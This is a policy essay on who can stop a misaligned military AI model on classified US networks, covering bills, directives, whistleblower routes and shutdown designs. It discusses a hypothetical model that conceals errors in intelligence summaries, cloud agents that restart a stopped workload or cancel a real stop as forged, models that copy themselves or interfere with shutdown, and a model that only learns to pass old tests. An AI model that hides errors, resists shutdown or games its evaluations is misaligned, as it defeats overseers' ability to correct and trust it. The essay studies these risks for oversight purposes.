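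Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in June that would clearly cover the example. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers with defense contracts to report "deceptive behavior" and other seriously worrying conduct by a frontier model within seven days, with no exception for behavior found in a test. It would apply only to models that the Defense Secretary designated, and a developer that supplied its model through an integrator might argue that it had no covered contract.

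The report would go first to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's opponent in the contract dispute. The Department would then have to send it to the contracting officer, the chief information officer, Cyber Command and several others, and notify Congress within a week. Authorizing officials are not on the list, although the Secretary could add their organizations.

The table shows how the existing rules would apply to the error-hiding model.

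| Rule | Would the laboratory finding trigger it? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | California's attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | New York's attorney general |
| Defense cyber incident clause | No | The Department |
| Defense safety defect clause | Only if the contract contains it and the fault could cause serious harm | The Department |
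| GSA's AI clause | Doubtful, because the delivered model has not changed | The agency |
| Voluntary framework | No | Nobody |
| False Claims Act | Only if the developer knowingly bills for a model that fails the contract | The Justice Department, or a private person on the government's behalf |

### What obliges officials to stop a model?

In 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "governable," calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior." Hiding errors is unintended behavior, but the principle doesn't specify who decides to use that ability, or when.

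The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets firmer rules for a narrower group of systems. If an autonomous weapon cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must end the attack or prompt its operator for further input. Trained operators must also have clear procedures to deactivate its functions. A model that summarizes intelligence is not a weapon system, even if an officer who chooses targets reads the summaries.

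President Trump ordered an update of the directive by early September 2026. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and the Department does not appear to have published a new version since.

The Biden administration's October 2024 *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* came closest to imposing a duty to stop. It applied to AI in national security systems and set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. Agencies had to test AI for these uses in realistic conditions and compare its benefits with its risks. If the tests did not show that the AI worked as intended, or the benefits did not clearly outweigh the remaining risks, the agency "should not use" it.

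That wording is weaker than an order to stop. No passage expressly required an agency to end a use that had stopped complying, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for up to a year at a time. The strictest rules might also not have applied to the error-hiding model. The framework presumed that a use was high-impact when AI was the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis, and an agency could argue that its analysts still wrote the final reports.

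The framework did help warnings reach the right person. Agencies had to monitor high-impact systems regularly and protect operators who reported unsafe or anomalous uses. They also had to update their whistleblower procedures so that people who used AI for military or intelligence work could report safety concerns.

### What replaced the 2024 framework

In June 2026 the White House memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's memorandum on national security AI "and associated guidance." The framework was written to carry out Biden's memorandum, so it was almost certainly rescinded too. Agencies must still test their AI systems, keep them controllable and hold commanders responsible for their use. But the public text of NSPM-11 has no counterpart to the framework's list of prohibited uses, written risk assessments or protections for operators.

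Nguyen and Horowitz, both former officials, discuss the change in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change in policy but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes the new standard to mean that a system is "severable the moment it goes wrong." The privacy group EPIC is much more critical in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), and thinks the memorandum only pays lip service to civil liberties. On shutdown, Nguyen's reading is reasonable as far as it goes, but it again describes an ability to cut off a system, which could go unused for months.

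The memorandum also defines "AI incident response," which includes dealing with unintentional drops in performance and technical malfunctions, but none of its public instructions uses the term. The drafters may have needed it for the classified annex, or somebody may have cut a duty that used it from an earlier draft.

The memorandum's firmest termination order requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies, including the ban on disabling a system without approval. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. No similar rule requires an agency to explain why it has kept a model that its developer calls unsafe.

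The policy on governing AI in national security systems, which was due by early September, could still create a real duty to stop a model. It does not appear to be public, but the President told its drafters to make it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian systems in the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21. That memorandum requires agencies to discontinue high-impact AI that does not meet its minimum practices. If the new policy has the same rule, officials might have to stop a noncompliant model on a classified network.

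### The defense authorization acts

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Department to remove AI models made by DeepSeek and certain other Chinese-linked companies from its systems because of their origin, not their behavior. The Department must also set up a team to assess and oversee AI models, which could eventually produce better tests. The act does not require anyone to shut down an American model that turns out to be misaligned.

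The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its fiscal 2027 bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes rules that would require covered systems to have methods for intervention or termination, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and enough monitoring data for the people in charge. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the repository covered the error-hiding model, an Army official could learn about a fault the Navy had already found, which the present rules do not ensure.

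The Senate committee's version had not become law by early December. *FY2027 NDAA* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the committee approved its bill 18 to 9 in June, and that the House voted down the terms of debate for its own bill the same month. The full House had passed a version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Even the Senate committee's rules would mostly ensure that a system can be stopped, without requiring anyone to stop it.

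Nobody outside government could use any of these policies to force an official to act. NSPM-11 expressly creates no rights enforceable in court, and the 2024 framework created none either. The Department's ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 are internal policy.

### An invented warning, step by step

Suppose a developer gives its model 500 long tasks in the laboratory and finds that the model concealed an error in six. The same version runs in a secret cloud region, where an Army intelligence unit uses it through an integrator's software. An official at a defense network agency authorized the cloud region, and an Army official authorized the unit's system.

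On day 1, the developer writes a report that names the model version, describes the fault and includes the test questions. The report is unclassified because the researchers used invented documents. The developer sends it to the integrator, with which it has a contract, and to the Department's chief digital and AI office. It also wants to tell the authorizing officials but does not know who they are.

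**Day 3.** The integrator's cleared staff know that the Army unit uses this version. They copy the report onto the secret network, tell the program office and ask the contracting officer for instructions. The cloud operator could disable the endpoint in minutes, but it also waits for instructions.

Clearance rules now slow things down. An unclassified warning can move up to a secret network fairly easily, but information must be reviewed before it comes back down. The Army wants to know whether the fault gets worse when the model can search a particular database. The researchers who could answer have no clearances, and the question might reveal how the unit works. One of the developer's few cleared employees may be able to help, once the Army agrees that this person has a need to know. Otherwise, someone has to rewrite the question in unclassified terms and get approval to send it.

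On **day 5**, the Army asks how much damage the fault has done. If the unit gives the model 100 long tasks a week and the fault is as common there as in the laboratory, about 31 of the 2,600 results from the past six months contain a concealed error. To find them, analysts need the final summaries, the source documents and a log of the model's steps. If the integrator's software kept only the summaries, an analyst often could not tell that anything was missing.

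Analysts could miss the fault even with good logs. If they checked a random sample of 200 results and spotted every error in it, they would still have about an 8 percent chance of finding none. Real analysts would miss some errors, so the chance is higher. An official who badly wanted to keep the model might take a sample with no detected errors as proof that the fault did not occur in the field. Running the developer's test questions on the deployed copy would be quicker and more informative.

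On day 8, the report reaches both authorizing officials. The Army official can tell the unit to stop using the model, and the network agency's official can have it taken out of service for everyone in the region. Neither has a deadline, and each might reasonably expect the other to act first, because the Army official knows what the unit would lose and the network official is responsible for the model.

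The next step depends largely on whether there is a substitute. If the unit's software already has a second approved model, the Army official can order a switch that afternoon. If not, a new model may need weeks of testing, and the official has to decide whether the unit can manage without a model in the meantime. A sensible compromise would be to limit the model to short tasks, where the tests found no fault, and have analysts check any long summaries against the sources. The checking would use up much of the time the model was supposed to save, so the official would have to make sure analysts kept doing it.

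The official could also accept the risk and change nothing. That would normally be lawful if the official had considered the evidence. Nobody would have to tell the developer, which might go on assuming its warning had worked.

### Going to an inspector general or Congress

Because its laboratory findings are unclassified, the developer can take them to the Defense Secretary, Congress or the public. It has to leave out anything it learned about the classified deployment, and its contract may limit what it can say publicly. It may also worry that officials will treat a public warning as hostility, as they did when Anthropic used the press to defend its limits on Claude.

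An uncleared researcher can likewise describe the tests to a member of Congress. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and they can sue an employer that retaliates. But the protection applies only if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and errors in intelligence summaries might not meet that standard.

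Employees of defense contractors and subcontractors have broader protection under 10 U.S.C. 4701, whether or not they hold clearances. An operator's engineer who thought the Army was ignoring the warning could report gross mismanagement of a defense contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law protects reports to:

- an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office
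- a member or committee of Congress
- a Defense Department employee who oversees the contract
- the Justice Department, a court or a grand jury
- a manager at the company who is responsible for investigating misconduct.

If the employer retaliates, the engineer can complain to the Department's inspector general and may later sue. But the law does not give anyone a new right to disclose classified information, so the engineer would have to share any classified details only with people who have the right access, and by secure means. Members of Congress do not need clearances, but their staff do. If the engineer gave the same details to a reporter, they could lose their clearance and be prosecuted.

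This law does not cover contractors' disclosures about intelligence agencies' activities. Those agencies' employees and contractors use a separate procedure to report an "urgent concern," which includes a serious or flagrant deficiency in an intelligence activity involving classified information. A model that regularly hid errors in intelligence reports could qualify. Differences of opinion about policy do not, however, and an agency might describe the dispute that way. Another law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, prohibits retaliation at work against people who make lawful disclosures.

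The employee first files a complaint with the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the complaint is not forwarded, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head through the inspector general and get instructions on how to do so securely. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence initially withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine that the inspector general had found credible. The Justice Department had advised him that it was not an urgent concern.

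Neither an inspector general nor a congressional committee can order the operator to stop the model. An inspector general can investigate and make recommendations, but the Defense Secretary may block some of the Defense Department inspector general's investigations on national security grounds if he explains the decision to Congress. Congress can question officials in a closed hearing, cut off funding or pass a law. Under the urgent-concern procedure, a complaint can take up to three weeks to reach the committees, and the model could keep running during that time.

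## Should a developer's finding of misalignment bind the government?

If a developer finds that its model is misaligned, the government should probably have to decide, quickly and in writing, whether to keep using it. The finding alone should not stop a military model. No developer appears to have publicly asked for the power to stop one this way, and Anthropic says it offered to give up any veto over operations. None of the main bills on the subject would let a company switch off a model that an agency runs.

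The dispute is about how much weight officials must give the developer's evidence. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026) separates the authority to stop a system from "epistemic standing," which concerns whose knowledge counts in that decision. A developer could have standing without authority, in which case officials would have to examine and answer its evidence but could still keep the model running. No public rule currently requires officials to answer a developer's warning or sets a deadline for acting on it.

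### The case for a binding power

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that developers often learn what a model can do before anyone else because they design the tests and interpret the results. They are especially likely to be the first to find hidden errors on a classified network. Perez does not want to leave the decision to developers, who have legal and financial reasons to keep their models running. But those reasons also make a developer's warning more credible, because a company that calls its own product unsafe risks losing sales.

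If an official objects that a laboratory finding does not show how the deployed copy behaves, government staff can test that copy. In the earlier example, the developer's copy concealed errors in 6 of 500 long tasks. If the deployed copy does so at the same rate, staff who run 500 similar tasks with known answers have only about a 0.2 percent chance of finding no concealed errors.

The fault also exists wherever the same weights run. A binding finding by the developer would apply to every copy at once, while an authorizing official can stop only the systems under their own authority. European law has a similar gap. Perez points out that an organization that finds a risk in a high-risk AI system must suspend its own use and notify others, but it cannot make anyone else stop using the system.

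The Defense Department's authorization process is based on the opposite idea, that the same software can carry different risks in different missions. This is a good reason not to shut off every copy of a model automatically. Doing so would take a working tool away from a unit that uses it only for short summaries.

Officials who depend on a model may also put off stopping it. Perez analyzed 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found that nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, about 80 percent. In 340 of those cases, somebody could have stopped it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. A classified cloud region usually has both, so the main danger there is that nobody will use them.

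These figures are only weak evidence about the military. Most of the incidents involve public harms such as deepfakes, and two language models did most of the coding. But the Department's conduct supports the same conclusion, since it took more than six months to remove a model it had formally called an unacceptable risk.

### The case against

Under Secretary Emil Michael objected that a private company could halt military operations, and the D.C. Circuit's majority accepted much of his argument. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, develop the objection in more detail. They think a state should control six things:

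- which outputs may inform which actions
- how the system divides tasks among models
- which version of a model runs
- what limits apply to its use
- what the system records
- who approves the final action.

If a company could force an agency to withdraw a version of a model, the agency would lose control over which version it runs. Wei and Shu call this "withdrawal leverage." They argue that once an institution has built its work around one model, even the possibility of withdrawal strengthens the supplier's bargaining position, whether or not the supplier means harm.

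Opponents of a binding power worry mainly about a supplier limiting what the military may do. Supporters could answer that a recall is different, because a developer that withdraws a model for hiding errors isn't objecting to the mission. That is a real difference, but a commander who loses the model during an operation may not care why it was withdrawn.

A developer could also abuse its power to force a shutdown. In a dispute over money or policy, it might describe a minor flaw as misalignment, or it might declare an old version unsafe in order to sell the new one. Requiring government staff to reproduce the fault before the shutdown takes effect would guard against this, but the government would then be making the decision, and the developer could only require it to investigate.

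An enemy might attack the stop channel too. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who plausibly asks can be "commandeered as easily as halted." A foreign intelligence service that had broken into the developer's network could send a false warning just before an attack and trick the military into switching off its own tool. Perez proposes authenticating every stop command and verifying the sender's authority, using equipment that the model cannot influence. Sending the warning to a person instead of a machine would also help, because government staff could rerun the tests and would have a good chance of exposing invented results.

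Suddenly losing a model could lead to deaths. When Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June 2026, users in allied governments had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A unit under fire would be in a much worse position. Perez compares some shutdowns to those at chemical plants, which operators shut down in sequence because stopping abruptly can cause the release they want to prevent. Supporters of a binding power can reply that a faulty model may also cause deaths, and that a ready substitute makes stopping safer. Much depends on how the model is used, since a hidden error in a list of targets could kill people, while one in a supply report is usually a nuisance.

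The objection that elected officials answer for war is harder to overcome. Wei and Shu note that the state remains legally accountable for military action even when it relies on commercial suppliers. Voters can remove a President who keeps a dangerous model or gives up a useful one, but they cannot remove a developer's chief executive. Voters also cannot hold anyone accountable for ignoring a secret warning, which is a good reason to record officials' decisions and show them to Congress but does not justify giving the decision to the company.

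A binding power might even make developers less willing to look for faults. If every serious finding shut off a paying customer's model, researchers could face pressure not to make one. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley raises a related worry about a proposed Pentagon program, that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if broad reporting rules apply to them.

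### How other AI laws handle stopping

Existing AI laws offer few models to copy. Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. Just three of those seven deal with an AI system while it is running:

- The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. No public authority has the power to use it, and the act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.
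- South Korea lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Whoever receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to.
- Vietnam requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and also lets government agencies require a suspension or recall.

None of these provisions makes a developer's finding binding on a government that runs its own copy of the model. Perez also found no American law written for AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. An authorizing official can still stop a model, but under general rules on information systems, which Perez did not survey.

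Even when a law sets a threshold for stopping an AI system, it often leaves the regulated company to judge whether the system has crossed it. An agency running the system on a classified network would have the same conflict of interest, because it would be judging a tool it wants to keep.

### Would the model stay off?

A valid shutdown order can fail if other software turns the model back on. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a hypothetical defense cloud in which five automated agents handle planning, scheduling, cyber defense, identity checks and continuity of service. The executive branch orders a high-risk AI workload to stop, and it stops. The scheduling agent then labels the workload critical and creates a standby copy. The stop order covers only the copies that existed when it was issued, so the continuity agent can start the new one.

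Each agent has followed its own rules, and none could have restarted the workload alone, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents can. In another sequence, the planning agent labels the workload critical and the cyber defense agent flags the official who ordered the stop as suspicious. This triggers a safeguard against forged orders, which cancels the stop even though the order is real.

Sahoo and Shenk worked out these results by hand and do not claim that any real system behaves this way. The standby route is plausible, though, because common cloud software is designed to restore a service to its intended state after an interruption. Sahoo and Shenk recommend recording a stop where the automated agents cannot change it, applying it to later copies, and refusing a restart when nobody can check the record. These measures would sometimes block legitimate work. They also want contracts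 to give a stop priority over uptime targets, since a provider that earns more for uptime has a reason to restart things automatically.

The paper leaves open who may order a provider to stop a military workload, because it assumes that the order is lawful. A cloud operator might receive a stop notice from the developer and an instruction from a commander to keep going. Somebody has to decide beforehand whose instruction prevails, because better software cannot settle that conflict. Under current practice, the operator would almost certainly follow the government.

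### What the bills in Congress would do

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes closest to connecting a developer's warning with an official who can act on it. Besides the seven-day reporting rule, it would require every "high-consequence" use of AI to have an accountable human decision-maker, or a chain of them, with the authority and practical ability to pause or end that use. These uses would include combining intelligence for lethal operations but might not include routine summaries.

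Before such a system began operating, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm in writing that the Department had tested it. The Department would also need logs, a plan for carrying on without the system, and shutdown procedures that include the circumstances requiring a shutdown.

Under the bill, the developer's report would not automatically go to the accountable decision-maker, and that person would have no deadline for responding to it. Congress could fix both problems by adding one sentence.

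The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would give the government the power to order a shutdown. Companies that operate the largest models commercially would have to be able to shut them down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day. In a statement from the Office of Congressman Lieu, one supporter argues that no law now guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems when they cause serious harm.

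The bill would not help much with the error-hiding model. It excludes anything that happens in structured testing, where the developer found the fault. If the deployed copy later hid an error, the Secretary would have to show that the copy had concealed an action from a "monitoring or shutdown mechanism," and it is unclear whether an analyst who checks summaries counts as one.

The bill also doesn't mention classified systems. Its duties fall mainly on the company that operates a model, and on a secret network that may be the cloud operator rather than the developer. If regulators applied the shutdown requirement to copies a developer had already handed over, the developer would need the kind of remote control that President Trump told agencies to prevent in his June memorandum. A statute would override the memorandum, but Congress should decide openly whether to require such control instead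 of leaving the question to regulators.

A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a Pentagon program for reporting and correcting AI incidents. According to Wiley's alert, the program would cover events in which an AI system "could foreseeably cause unintended harm," which might include a laboratory finding of misalignment. Subcontractors at any tier could make protected reports, including a developer that supplies its model through an integrator. Under the draft, a good-faith report would not by itself lead to adverse contract action. This would give little protection to a company already in a dispute with the Department, because officials could cite some other reason. The draft does not appear to let anyone order a model stopped.

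The annual defense authorization act is the most likely place for any of these rules. *The NDAA* (2026), a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold for the Institute for Law & AI, describes it as one of the few bills Congress must pass every year and counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. One creates a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on AI, including its evaluation. The Department could probably set its own deadline for answering developers' warnings, without waiting for Congress.

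### Five designs compared

Nobody appears to have proposed a developer's right of withdrawal, an independent body with security clearance, or automatic suspension specifically for classified military models. The versions in the table are hypothetical and draw on proposals for other settings. Their time limits are only examples.

| Design | Who decides | How fast | If the developer and agency disagree | Who has proposed it |
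|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual right to withdraw | The developer | When the notice period ends | The agency must stop, but if it refuses, the developer can probably recover only money | Nobody publicly, for classified systems |
| Duty to decide and give written reasons | An agency official | Within a fixed time, such as five days | The agency's decision stands, but there is a record of it | Perez, for users' evidence under European law |
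| Independent cleared body | The body's members | Hours or days | The body's order stands unless someone with higher authority reverses it | Nobody publicly, for classified systems |
| Automatic suspension unless an official accepts the risk | A named official | At a deadline, such as 72 hours | The official can keep the model by signing for the risk | Nobody publicly, for classified systems |
| Tested substitute model | The agency | Minutes, once the substitute is ready | It does not settle the dispute but makes stopping easier | Wei and Shu; both bills also contain parts of the idea |

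A duty to decide keeps control with the government. Perez proposes a similar duty for European regulators, who would have to evaluate credible evidence from an AI system's users and give a reasoned decision within a set period. Extending that duty to a developer's evidence would be a small step. An official could still write a poor justification, but an inspector general or a congressional committee could later read it.

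The rule must also cover cases where officials don't answer. Under Lieu's bill, if the Secretary does not rule on a company's petition within five days, the company loses. If the same rule applied to a safety warning, officials could keep a faulty model by doing nothing.

An independent body could judge the evidence without depending on the model for its own work. Its members would need clearances, access to both the developer's tests and the agency's logs, and enough staff to respond at night. Existing expert groups have less power. Perez describes a European scientific panel that can alert regulators to a dangerous model but cannot compel them to act. He also describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the arrangement.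 Such evaluators could confirm a developer's warning, or issue one the developer would rather avoid, but they could not stop a military system.

The President could appoint the body's members and keep the right to overrule them in writing, which would answer the objection about elected officials. The body would still be slow to set up, and it might have very few cases.

Officials tend to delay, and automatic suspension makes delay the safer outcome because the model stops if they do nothing. Perez discusses a technical version, in which chips stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator renews their authorization. For a classified system, the authorization to operate could include a condition that suspends a model version 72 hours after a credible warning unless a named official accepts the risk in writing, which would not require special chips.

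Officials might start signing acceptances as a matter of routine. Making each one expire could discourage this. Perez wants emergency stop orders to lapse after a short time unless the government shows again that they are necessary, and permission to keep using a suspect model could work the same way. An official who had to sign again every two weeks, with the latest test results attached, would be less likely to forget the problem.

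A tested substitute would help under any of the other designs. Wei and Shu suggest converting every model's output to a common format so that military software does not depend on one model's particular behavior. They would also have agencies ask, before buying a system, whether the mission could continue if a supplier withdrew or its model failed certification. Wei and Shu want this mainly to protect the state from its suppliers, but an agency that could continue without a model is also freer to heed a supplier that reports a fault in it. The architecture they recommend is untested, and Shu is affiliated with an institute named after it, but the basic advice to keep models replaceable is still sensible.

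Keeping a second model ready costs money. The substitute may be less capable, but it does not have to match the first model. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should be able to maintain a defined minimum of service when an AI system stops. For an intelligence unit, that minimum might be summaries of urgent reports, with analysts doing the rest by hand.

### How a combined rule might work

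The best rule would probably combine automatic suspension with written reasons and a tested substitute. In the error-hiding example, the developer would send its report and test questions to one Department office. That office would authenticate the report and pass it within a day to every official whose systems use that version of the model. Government staff would rerun the tests while the officials decided. After 72 hours, the model would stop doing long tasks on each system unless the official responsible for that system had signed to keep it.

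Three days is fast enough for this fault. A unit that gives the model 100 long tasks a week would receive about 1.2 results with concealed errors each week, so a three-day wait would add about 0.5. If fifty units used the model at the same rate, the wait would add about 26. Those errors matter, but accepting them may be better than shutting off the model in all fifty units over a false report.

Other faults need a shorter deadline. If the developer found that its model was copying itself to other servers or interfering with shutdown commands, three days could be far too long. The operator could suspend the model within the hour under an instruction the agency had approved in advance, and an official could review the suspension the same day. If a copy were running on a ship in combat, the commander might need authority to postpone the suspension until the crew could manage without the model.

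The rule should also cover turning the model back on. Perez found no law or policy that identifies who may approve this or what evidence they need. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the weakness that had worried the government, and users regained access in stages. On a classified network, the fix would usually be a new model. The official who approves it should see its results on the tests that exposed the fault and on new tests the developer has not seen, in case the new model has only learned to pass the old ones.
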